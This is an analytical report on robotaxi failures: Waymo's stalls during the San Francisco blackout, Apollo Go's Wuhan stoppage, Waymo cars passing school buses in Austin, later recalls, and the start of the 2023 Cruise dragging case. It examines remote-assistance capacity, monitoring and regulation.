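A fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes a car sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it can cross and waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) gave a timeline of the day in a filing of 30 January to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of two state agencies that issue robotaxi permits.

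| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 PM | First dark signals detected; Waymo's cars cross them without notable problems |
| About 3 PM | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 PM | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers take longer |
| About 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up its efforts to park or recall cars |
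| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Waymo's staff must have known about the power cut by about 3 PM, two hours before the requests surged. At a hearing of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors on 2 March, the company gave two reasons for not suspending service sooner, The Voice of San Francisco reported. It wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and PG&E's estimates of when the power would return had been too optimistic. The first reason justifies finishing trips that had already begun, but it does not explain why Waymo kept accepting new ones in the blacked-out area.

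Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in that area. They logged 1,593 stoppage events, an average of 1.9 per vehicle. California's reporting rules define a stoppage event as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which a vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these events the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it.

Waymo says that dark signals did not cause all of these stops. Some cars may have stopped because of heavy traffic, another driver's erratic behaviour or an obstruction such as a stationary vehicle. The company also says that only an expert's review of each event could show whether the car needed the help it received. This is fair, although Waymo has the logs and could have reviewed at least a sample. The causes also overlap, since a car stuck in traffic may have been queuing behind another Waymo that was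 waiting at a dark signal.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a statement the company published a few days later. If every stoppage event had happened at a dark signal, there would have been about 23 stoppage events for every 100 crossings. The real figure must be lower, so most crossings probably went smoothly.

These numbers don't measure how long the cars stood still. Each event lasted at least two minutes, so the total was at least 53 vehicle-hours, or an average of about five cars stopped at a time. If the average stop lasted 20 minutes, about 48 cars were stopped at a time. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its vehicles had blocked traffic, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

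### What the city's emergency services reported

SFCTA counts at least 63 manual retrievals, just under 4% of the 1,593 events, which is consistent with Waymo's figure of 96%. SFCTA also states that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused events with vehicles, because only 829 robotaxis were in the area.

A low share of retrievals can still include serious cases. SFCTA reports that three or more of Waymo's cars got in the way of emergency crews. They held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed fire crews heading to two fires, one of them at the substation. In its filing, Waymo mentions two cars that first responders moved by hand and declines to speculate about what else first responders experienced.

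Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told the supervisors that problems with the robotaxis began almost immediately after the power went out. Her department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie then tried his own contacts among Waymo's executives and got through almost at once. Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who called the hearing, compared the wait with the 30-second limit that he said state law sets.

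The hotline mattered because a firefighter standing next to a stopped car knows where it is and what it is blocking. Waymo attributed the hotline's slow answers to the same surge in remote assistance requests. If so, one overload delayed both the cars' requests and calls from people at the scene. Separate staff for the hotline would have kept at least one of these channels open.

Outsiders waited much longer for basic facts, learning the number of stops almost six weeks after the blackout. At a conference before the commission on 9 January, a Waymo representative declined to give the number of stalled vehicles or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Waymo voluntarily disclosed both three weeks later but maintained that it could keep similar data confidential in future.

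### Whether a backlog explains the stops

Waymo says a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests created a backlog, so some cars waited at junctions for an answer. The published numbers allow a rough test. If the cars had made all 7,000 crossings in the six hours from noon to 6 PM and sent a request at every one, Waymo's 70 agents would have received about 19 requests a minute. At 30 seconds per answer, they could have handled 140 a minute, so the requests would have taken up only about 14% of their time. That average load would not have caused a backlog, and the true average was probably even lower because the ADS asked for confirmation at only some signals.

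The figure of 70 agents dates from February 2026, when Waymo had about 3,000 vehicles. In December 2025 it had more than 2,500, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. If staffing grew in proportion to the fleet, about 58 agents were on duty during the blackout, and they could have answered 116 requests a minute, still six times the average demand.

Waymo has not disclosed when the requests arrived, so a sharp peak could have overwhelmed its agents, but the peak would need to have been extremely sharp. Even if all 7,000 crossings had taken place in the 55 minutes before Waymo suspended service, they would have produced 127 requests a minute. Seventy agents could barely have kept up with that rate, and 58 would have fallen behind.

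If requests took longer to handle, even a moderate peak could cause agents to fall behind. Thirty seconds may be too short to judge a dark junction in heavy rain, when other drivers are unsure whose turn it is. If half the crossings fell in those 55 minutes, there would be 64 requests a minute. Seventy agents would then fall behind if answers took more than 66 seconds on average.

Many of the agents may also have been busy with other work. The 70 serve every city where Waymo operates, and they include the Event Response Team. If 20 were free to answer questions about San Francisco's signals, at 30 seconds each they could handle 40 requests a minute. With 64 requests arriving a minute, the queue would grow by 24 every minute. After ten minutes, 240 cars would be waiting, and the next car to send a request would wait six minutes for an answer, three times the minimum for a stop to count as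 a stoppage event.

A queue like this can also make itself longer, because a waiting car blocks the vehicles behind it, including robotaxis that may then request help too. The number of robotaxis in the area limits how long the queue can get, because a car stuck at one signal cannot reach the next and send another request.

The backlog explanation is therefore plausible, but it depends on facts that Waymo has not disclosed. Four figures would confirm it or rule it out: the number of requests per minute, the time agents spent on each, the number of agents available, and how long the cars waited. They would also show which remedy was needed. If there was a brief peak in requests, Waymo could call in extra staff. If agents were slow to answer, it could give them a better view of the junction. If they were busy with requests from other cities, it would need to reserve some agents for emergencies.

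### An alert and a blackout area

Waymo had made two changes by the time of its filing. The first is an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. Each agent saw only a single dark junction, so the pattern, like the honking on Second Street, would show up only in a count across many cars.

The alert might still come late. On Waymo's timeline, requests rose far above normal at about 5 PM, so an alert based on them would have gained the company less than an hour. An alarm based on the number of dark signals that cars detected, including those they crossed without sending a request, could have gone off soon after noon. Waymo's filing describes only the alert based on requests.

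The second change lets Waymo mark a region as blacked out. Cars there receive this as extra context, so the ADS can expect dark signals and needs to request confirmation for fewer of them. Waymo said in December that it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and that they had worked well in smaller outages. But a rule that produces a few requests from a small fleet can produce hundreds from a large one, and in a blackout they may all come at once.

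Fewer requests also mean that people look at fewer junctions. Police officers directed traffic at some of San Francisco's junctions that evening, and a car that treated one of those as an ordinary four-way stop could drive against an officer's signals. An agent might have noticed the officer under the old rule, but under the new one the ADS may proceed without sending a request if its confidence is high enough. Other cars in the marked area could make the same mistake, since they would all be running the same software. The change is probably still an improvement, given what happened without it, but Waymo would need to review a sample of crossings afterwards to find errors that no car had reported.

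Two academics told Reuters that regulators should impose additional permit conditions on companies whose fleets exceed a certain size. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and once advised the federal road safety regulator, argued that operators should have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test than the blackout, because it could bring down mobile networks as well as power lines. A car without a connection could not reach the extra staff or receive notice that it was in a marked area.

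### The Wuhan outage

The stoppage in Wuhan may have involved such a loss of connection. According to a police notice quoted in HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, the city's police began receiving calls at 8:57 PM on 31 March about Apollo Go cars that had stopped in the road and could not move. In the notice, issued in the early hours of 1 April, the police gave system failure as their preliminary finding. They said passengers had left the cars safely, nobody was hurt, and the investigation was continuing.

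The notice did not give the number of cars that stopped. In a video cited in a Reuters report carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, a traffic police officer put it at 100 or more. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) estimates 80 to 100, on ring roads and other main routes, and reports several rear-end collisions. Carscoops (2026), a motoring site, gives about 200. About 100 seems the best supported figure, since the police officer is the closest to an official source.

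The share of the fleet that stopped is also unclear. Sing Tao Headline's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) puts Apollo Go's Wuhan fleet at about 400 vehicles, but Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, puts it at more than 1,000. A hundred cars would be a quarter of the first figure and less than a tenth of the second. None of these accounts gives the number of cars that kept driving, which would help to identify the cause, because a fault that cut off every car from Baidu's servers should have affected the whole fleet.

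One passenger, a Mr Lu, told reporters that his car stopped in the middle of an elevated road with lorries speeding past on both sides. The SOS button did not connect him to anyone, and the system repeatedly cut off his calls from the screen in the back seat. Shortly after 10 PM, after nearly two hours, the car drove itself to the hard shoulder. He stayed inside because he did not know where he could safely walk. Police and an Apollo Go driver reached him at about 11 PM.

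If Mr Lu's times are right, his car stopped well before 8:57 PM, when the police say the calls began. Baidu could have detected the stop from its own data before then. The company has not said publicly when its staff first noticed a problem or what they did about it.

Other passengers had mixed results with the help lines. One called customer service more than 20 times before getting through, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Another reached an agent through the SOS button in about ten seconds, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). A message on the screen had said staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody had come after ten, so the agent offered a refund and the passenger got out. The help lines were probably overloaded, since some calls connected and others did not, though a partial network fault could have had the same effect.

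The police officer in the video confirmed that the car doors did open, but a passenger on an elevated road had to choose between staying in a stationary car that other vehicles might hit and walking through fast traffic. Several passengers called the police because they could not reach anyone at Apollo Go.

### Lost connection or an engineer's command

The official term "system failure" could describe almost any fault in Baidu's cars, servers or network. Press reports give more specific but conflicting explanations.

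凤凰网 reported, without naming a source, that the cars lost communication with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a minimal risk strategy of stopping on the spot. Chinese rules use this term for the actions an ADS takes to reach a minimal risk condition. Customer service agents told at least two passengers that there was a network problem, but HK01 describes this as their standard explanation that night, so it is weak evidence about the cause.

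NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, which cites Nikkei Asia and Reuters, reports a different preliminary finding, that Baidu's engineers had ordered cars to stop in place mid-trip so the engineers could collect data. Carscoops attributes this claim to an unnamed source. If it is true, the connection was working well enough to deliver the order, and the fault lay in a human decision that the cars carried out.

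Mr Lu's car reached the shoulder by itself after nearly two hours, so its sensors, steering and driving software must have been working by then. That counts against permanent damage in the car, but it fits both a lost connection and a command to stop, since either a restored connection or a new command could have released it. Baidu should be able to tell which happened from its logs, which would contain a gap in the messages before each stop if the connection was lost, or an instruction with a time and a sender if the cars were commanded to stop.

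An industry insider suggested a third possibility to the Chinese outlet The Paper, that an unexpected event had set off a safety self-check. The insider compared the stops with those in San Francisco, saying Waymo's cars had also carried out a minimal risk strategy. But according to Waymo's filing, its cars were waiting for an answer before crossing a junction. More agents could have got those cars moving, but would have done little for cars that had lost contact with their operator.

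On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised to publish the investigation's results. According to press coverage in late April, a final report was expected by the end of May. Neither the government nor Baidu had publicly explained the cause by 23 July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). FintecDaily reported on 5 September that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause or its fixes. No public finding seems to have appeared since.

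The authorities acted without first explaining the fault publicly. Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service on 1 April. That month, four national agencies summoned eight companies and told them to inspect their own operations. China also stopped issuing new robotaxi licences, according to Reuters' *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), so no company could add cars, start pilot projects or enter new cities. Regulators finished an industry-wide review in late June and resumed issuing licences in July, after a pause of about three months.

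Apollo Go has returned to Wuhan on a smaller scale. Residents saw its cars on the streets from early July, some with safety drivers, and by 3 August passengers could book rides in three districts. A month later, FintecDaily described the service as a limited trial that avoided the busy city centre. Passengers in Caidian district could order a car but waited a long time without getting one.

### What China's safety standard requires

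China issued its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Legal Daily's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), which reproduces the industry ministry's announcement, says the standard covers passenger and goods vehicles at Levels 3 and 4. A Level 3 system drives by itself but needs a person ready to take over. A Level 4 system, such as a robotaxi's, needs no driver under the conditions it is designed for.

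The standard requires an ADS to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human, and it specifies when and how the system must carry out a minimal risk strategy. Manufacturers must also have processes for managing safety from design to daily use. The standard replaces a recommended one from 2024, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. A Baidu company and 18 vehicle manufacturers helped draft the new standard. Work on it began in 2025, so the Wuhan outage did not prompt it.

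The rule most relevant to Wuhan concerns lost communication. According to 凤凰网, the draft submitted for approval in June required an ADS to respond to unstable communication or a failure of remote assistance by carrying out a reasonable control strategy with its onboard systems, without leaving the problem to remote staff. TechNode confirms that the final text covers remote assistance, but the wording of this rule may have changed between June and July.

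Much depends on what counts as reasonable. A car that loses its connection on an elevated road could stop at once, continue to the shoulder, or take the next exit and park. Stopping at once requires the least from the ADS but leaves passengers in the same position as Mr Lu. An earlier draft addressed this for Level 3 cars. Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) reported in February that if the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the system can move the car out of traffic before stopping it. A tester could check the same ability in a robotaxi by cutting its connection on an elevated road closed to other traffic.

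That test would involve only one car, however. 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태…자율주행 산업의 위기인가, 다음 단계의 시작인가*, reports an argument from Chinese media that a safe stop may be right for one vehicle but becomes a new hazard when dozens stop together. On a three-lane road, one stopped car leaves two lanes open, but three stopped side by side block the road, including for the crews coming to move them. A standard that judges each car's response separately could approve a fleet whose cars block roads in this way.

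*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) summarises new rules in Shanghai for driverless test and demonstration vehicles. Its author compiled the guide with the help of language models and warns that it is not authoritative. According to the guide, the operator must send staff to an immobilised vehicle within 15 minutes. The rules require one remote safety officer per vehicle by default, though with special approval an officer may oversee up to three. By comparison, Waymo had about 43 vehicles per agent in February.

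At Shanghai's lowest permitted staffing ratio, about 33 people would be assigned to 100 stopped cars. They could call every passenger within minutes if the connection still works. Sending someone to every car within 15 minutes would be much harder, because an operator that keeps enough crews for an ordinary night's breakdowns would suddenly need up to 100, and they would have to travel on roads blocked by its own cars.

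### Recognising a shared failure early

Robotaxis stop for many harmless reasons, so an employee who sees one stopped on a map has little cause for alarm, even if it is the first car to stop in a shared failure. The failure becomes apparent when many cars stop at once.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars on the road, and each makes one unplanned ten-minute stop in every 100 hours of driving. If the stops are independent, fewer than two cars will be stopped at a time on average, and the probability of finding ten or more stopped at once is about 1 in 100,000. An alarm that checked every ten minutes and went off at ten cars would give a false alarm about once every two years. These rates are invented, and real stops cluster at rush hour and in bad weather, so an operator would need a higher threshold at those times. But it could still suspect a common cause before 100 cars had stopped.

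San Francisco's failure developed over hours, so this alarm could have given Waymo time to stop accepting rides, call in more agents and park cars before the evening, while the cars could still cross dark junctions without much trouble. The published accounts of the Wuhan stoppage do not establish how quickly the cars stopped. If they all lost their connection at the same time, an alarm could not have prevented the stoppage, but it could have allowed the operator to send crews out sooner.

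The best protection against a sudden failure is put in place beforehand. If a lost connection caused the Wuhan stops, Baidu needed software that could get a car off the road without help. If its engineers sent a bad command, the simpler precaution of sending it to one parked car and checking the result before sending it to more might have been enough. An operator could also make its servers reject any order to stop a moving car on a fast road unless a second person approves it.

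### Why the cars were slow to clear

One fault can stop a whole fleet, but each car may need separate work to get it moving again. Recovery is especially slow when it depends on the thing that failed. Waymo's cars were waiting for agents, and the same agents were supposed to get them moving. If a failed connection stopped Apollo Go's cars, staff would have needed that connection to move them remotely. Meanwhile, many of their passengers could not reach the help lines they depended on.

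A second supplier protects against some of these faults. A car with SIM cards from two mobile networks can stay connected if one network fails, but both connections lead to the same servers, so the extra card does not help if the servers fail. Similarly, having agents in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines protects Waymo against a power cut at any one centre, but not against a surge of requests in a shared queue.

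Waymo stopped offering rides in San Francisco at about 5:55 PM, but this did not clear the streets because its cars still had to find somewhere to park or return to a depot. Cars returning from the blacked-out area had to cross junctions where the traffic lights were out, and the power cut had also reached Waymo's facilities.

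## Waymo vehicles and stopped school buses in Austin

Between August 2025 and mid-January 2026, the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) in Texas counted 24 times that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus. None of the cars hit anyone, so there was no crash to alert Waymo's staff. By contrast, people noticed the stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan because the cars blocked roads.

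Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The stop arm is a hinged sign that swings out from the side of the bus while children get on or off. In Texas, a driver who stops but drives on too early also breaks the law.

### From a television report to a recall

The first public case came from Atlanta, where the local station WXIA-TV broadcast a video in September 2025 of a Waymo car driving around a school bus (Michigan Public, 2025). NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in response on 17 October. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street on 22 September, stopped, and then steered around the front of the bus and down its left side, near children who were getting off. NHTSA had only this one report, but it considered earlier incidents of the same kind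 likely because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

The Atlanta case also prompted Austin ISD to search the video from its buses, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The search found 19 violations between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November.

Waymo began installing a software fix on 5 November and told the district in a letter that day that updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November, in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that Waymo's cars had passed five more buses since that letter. One car drove past moments after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The lawyers concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". Both Waymo's assurance and the lawyers'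 conclusion were premature, because the fix did not reach the last cars until 17 November and all five violations could have involved cars without it.

The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said the company "did not agree with our risk assessment", according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during those hours and whether it planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

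On 1 December, another Waymo car passed a bus that had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute, Sneed said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025). By then every car had the November update meant to prevent this. The next day Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall, which the company filed on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. The recall's remedy was the same update, so it made no further changes to the cars.

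By mid-January the district's count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own inquiry on 23 January (Education Week, 2026). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them.

The district recorded about 1.5 violations a week before the fix and a total of five in the eight weeks after it. These counts were too small to show whether the fix had helped. If school holidays took up three of the eight weeks, an unchanged rate would have produced about 7.5 violations in the remaining five weeks, and chance alone would give five or fewer about a quarter of the time.

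On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy is adequate. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. If its total includes Austin's first 19, at least 20 must have happened after the fix. Austin had recorded only five of those by mid-January, so the rest happened later or in other cities. The period after the fix was much longer than the period before it, so a majority does not mean that violations became more frequent.

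The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The lack of citations is fairly good evidence of improvement in Austin, where every bus has cameras, but weaker evidence in a city where a citation depends on a police officer or a bystander seeing the car.

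### Who found the violations first

The fault Waymo described in its recall report came from combining two features that each seem reasonable on their own. Waymo designs its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In mid-September 2025, it gave most of the fleet a software release with a new method of predicting what other road users will do. Together, these features could cause the ADS of a car waiting for a school bus to wrongly calculate that the car was holding up the bus, and drive on to clear the way.

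Waymo found one event itself. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had folded back. According to the report published by NHTSA, Waymo attributed the discovery to "field monitoring" but did not explain the term or say when it made the discovery. The event did not lead to a citation.

The Atlanta incident happened on the same day, and the two may be the same event. But NHTSA described the Atlanta car as stopping first, and Waymo initially gave a different explanation. The company said the car had approached from an angle where the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible (Insurance Journal, 2025).

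Nothing published shows that Waymo found any of the Austin violations before the bus cameras did. Its engineers identified the fault in October while analysing a rise in the number of times its cars passed buses with the stop arm out. Waymo was therefore tracking such events by then, but it could have learned of them from outside the company. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* explains that Austin's citations go to a vehicle's registered owner, which for these cars is Waymo. The earliest incident among the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault was on 25 September.

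In December 2025, NHTSA told Waymo to state how it first learned of each incident and, for any it found internally, which process found it (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). Waymo's answers were due on 20 January 2026 but do not appear to be public.

The fault also does not explain every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, so at least seven of Austin's first 19 violations had another cause or one that Waymo had not established. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations in a period that began in May 2025, months before the September release. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks whether Waymo's cars had been passing stopped buses all along and, if so, why the company had not noticed or acted. If the behaviour was new, miles driven safely on older software were a poor guide to the new release.

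Austin's school bus cameras were good at detecting violations because they worked independently of the cars. They record vehicles that pass while the bus's stop arms are out, whether or not the automated driving system has recognised the bus. The camera system automatically sends suspected violations to BusPatrol, a company that runs such cameras, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

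The district overlooked the pattern for weeks. Its bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo, and each video showed one vehicle passing one bus, which human drivers also do. A weekly count of violations by registered owner would probably have revealed the pattern in September, without any new equipment. Koopman notes that most of the reports came from Austin because of its cameras, whereas reports from Atlanta depended on someone witnessing a violation. The two cities' totals therefore can't be used to determine where Waymo's cars behaved worse.

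### An agent's answer on 12 January

On 3 March, the NTSB published its preliminary findings on one Austin incident. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped to pick up students. It was daylight, the weather was clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.

According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for a reply, a fourth vehicle passed the bus on the Waymo car's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle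 behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

Most of the departures described so far went wrong because no person looked at the scene in time. Here the car had stopped lawfully, and its ADS sent the right question to a trained person, who gave the wrong answer. The car would have obeyed the law by staying where it was, so the human answer made the outcome worse. The ADS can reject bad advice, but it had little basis for doing so here because the question was about something it was already unsure of.

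Waymo could reduce this risk by requiring a second agent to confirm every "No", since a mistaken "No" sends a car past children, while a mistaken "Yes" makes a passenger wait perhaps a minute. Suppose agents give a mistaken "No" once in 100 times. If their mistakes were independent, two agents would both be wrong once in 10,000 times. But both would be looking at the same video. If half the mistakes came from a view poor enough to mislead anyone, the second agent would catch only the other half, and a mistaken "No" would still get through about once in 200 times.

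A more cautious ADS could also keep the car still after a "No" for as long as its own cameras might be detecting a stop arm. The car would sometimes wait needlessly, and if it waited too long behind a parked bus, it would become an obstruction. I think those drawbacks are worth accepting on a street with schoolchildren.

The November fix could have worked as intended without preventing this incident. It stopped the ADS from driving on to avoid holding up a bus, but this car drove on after an agent's answer. To judge whether the remedy was adequate, NHTSA will have to separate violations that the update should have prevented from those with a different cause.

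The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and it warns that its preliminary information may change. It has not published what the agent's screen displayed, how long the agent looked, or how long the car had been waiting. The agent might have misread a clear picture, pressed the wrong button, or answered correctly from a view in which the signals were hidden. The remedy would be better training in the first case, a better interface in the second, and better video in the third.

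One incident is not enough to estimate an error rate for Waymo's agents. The NTSB is examining another violation, on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route, but it has not said whether an agent was involved. Koopman expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the inquiry opened, or between January 2027 and January 2028.

### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's two recalls in spring 2026 also involved cars that failed to stop or drove where they shouldn't have. The table compares them with the school-bus recall, with days counted from the first event in each of Waymo's reports.

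| | School buses | Flooded roads | Freeway construction zones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles recalled | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| First event in Waymo's report | 22 September 2025 | 20 April 2026 | 11 April 2026 |
| How the fault came to light | Waymo's monitoring, a television report and bus cameras | A car drove into a flood; Waymo gave no further detail | Waymo did not state; police and passengers saw at least one of the May entries |
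| First restriction on driving | None known | Same day | At least 9 days |
| Decision to recall | 71 days | 4 days | 58 days |

The flood case was noticed fastest, probably because the car itself was in trouble. On a 40 mph road in San Antonio, an empty car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. The flood swept it away, according to The Washington Times (2026). An operator soon notices a missing car but may not notice one that passes a stopped school bus and then completes its trip.

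The same-day response looks less impressive because, as EVwire reported, another empty Waymo car had needed recovery from high water earlier that month. Waymo's chronology, published by NHTSA, starts with the later event.

On 20 April, as an interim measure, Waymo barred its cars from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, using weather controls and map changes. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter of 11 May, required Waymo to file an amended report and noted that the final remedy was still in development. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reported that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas that month because its cars were entering flooded streets.

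Waymo took longer to respond to the freeway entries. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the dates but not how Waymo learned of each event. Waymo's Field Safety Committee first met on 20 April, nine days after the first Phoenix entry and one day after five more. The first entry may well have looked like an isolated mistake. After the seven Bay Area entries on 18 May, the committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again. Police had chased one of those cars, so Waymo almost certainly knew about it.

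Waymo's software remedy made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone, and the company gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had already entered one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June. But Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, and that another tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the fleet's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and banned it on 11 November.

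Waymo restricted its cars after the floods and the freeway entries, but it is not known to have done so for school buses, even after its engineers had identified the fault. The pause that Austin ISD wanted would have taken the cars off the road for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours. Koopman suggests less drastic measures, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to keep the cars away from buses. Either could have protected children while Waymo worked on the software. The company's best argument against a full pause is that passengers would have taken other cars, whose human drivers also pass school buses. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street were not Waymo's.

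### What a low crash rate leaves out

Waymo answered criticism of the violations with its crash record. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the company claimed a fivefold reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers, and 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. More recently it has claimed 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes, Potter reports. These comparisons are Waymo's own, but the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) cites the newspaper's analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

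Those figures matter a great deal in deciding whether the cars should be on the road. If they are right, the fleet prevents many injuries, and the school-bus violations have caused none so far. But a crash rate counts only crashes, so Austin's 24 violations did not affect it, and ten times as many without a crash would not have either. The rate also doesn't measure how many of the violations Waymo found itself.

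The lack of collisions also does not show that passing the buses was safe. If each pass had a 10% chance of hitting a child, 24 passes in a row would end without a collision about 8% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, the Austin record alone rules out only risks above roughly 12% per pass. Even a much lower risk would be unacceptable, though the true figure is probably far lower because the cars can still detect and avoid people. Waymo told Fox Business that its records showed the cars proceeding cautiously when no one was present, but the district's account of the student who was still in the road suggests that at least one car passed when someone was.

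A direct comparison at school buses would be more useful, but the published claims conflict. In January, Waymo said that it handles thousands of school-bus encounters a week and was "confident" that it performs better than human drivers (Republic World, *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses*, 2026). Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record of violations is perhaps ten times worse than theirs. Settling this would require knowing how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encounter, and how many they pass illegally. In December, NHTSA asked Waymo for its count of encounters.

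Even that comparison would measure how often the cars break the rule, not how well Waymo detects the violations. An investigator could use Austin's videos to measure detection, because the cameras record violations without relying on Waymo's software. The investigator would count how many of the 24 recorded violations Waymo had identified before anyone outside the company told it about them. If Waymo had identified 18, for example, its monitoring would have caught 75% of them. The result would apply only to school buses in Austin, since closed freeway lanes and flooded roads have no comparable set of cameras.

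## The 2023 Cruise crash and California's reporting rules

Austin's school bus cameras could catch Waymo's cars partly because Waymo did not control the recordings. After most incidents, the fullest recording is in the robotaxi, and officials see it only if the operator hands it over. On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet along a San Francisco street. General Motors (GM) owned about 80% of Cruise, a robotaxi company. The car recorded the dragging, and more than 100 Cruise employees knew about it by the next morning. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says it learned of the dragging from another government agency.

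Most of what the public knows comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and GM hired to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators. Cruise filed the report with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors but no regulators, so their account of the disputed meetings comes mainly from Cruise's side. Luu has published detailed notes on the report, including its minute-by-minute timeline.

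### Why the car moved again

At 9:29 p.m. a woman was crossing at Fifth and Market Streets against a red light when a human-driven Nissan hit her. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked but still hit her. What happened next depended on how its ADS classified the collision:

1. The car came to a complete stop.
2. The ADS classified the collision as a side impact with a pedestrian, although it was frontal, as Cruise later acknowledged.
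3. The ADS then tried to reach a minimal risk condition away from traffic, so it started to pull over.
4. The car moved forward at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath.
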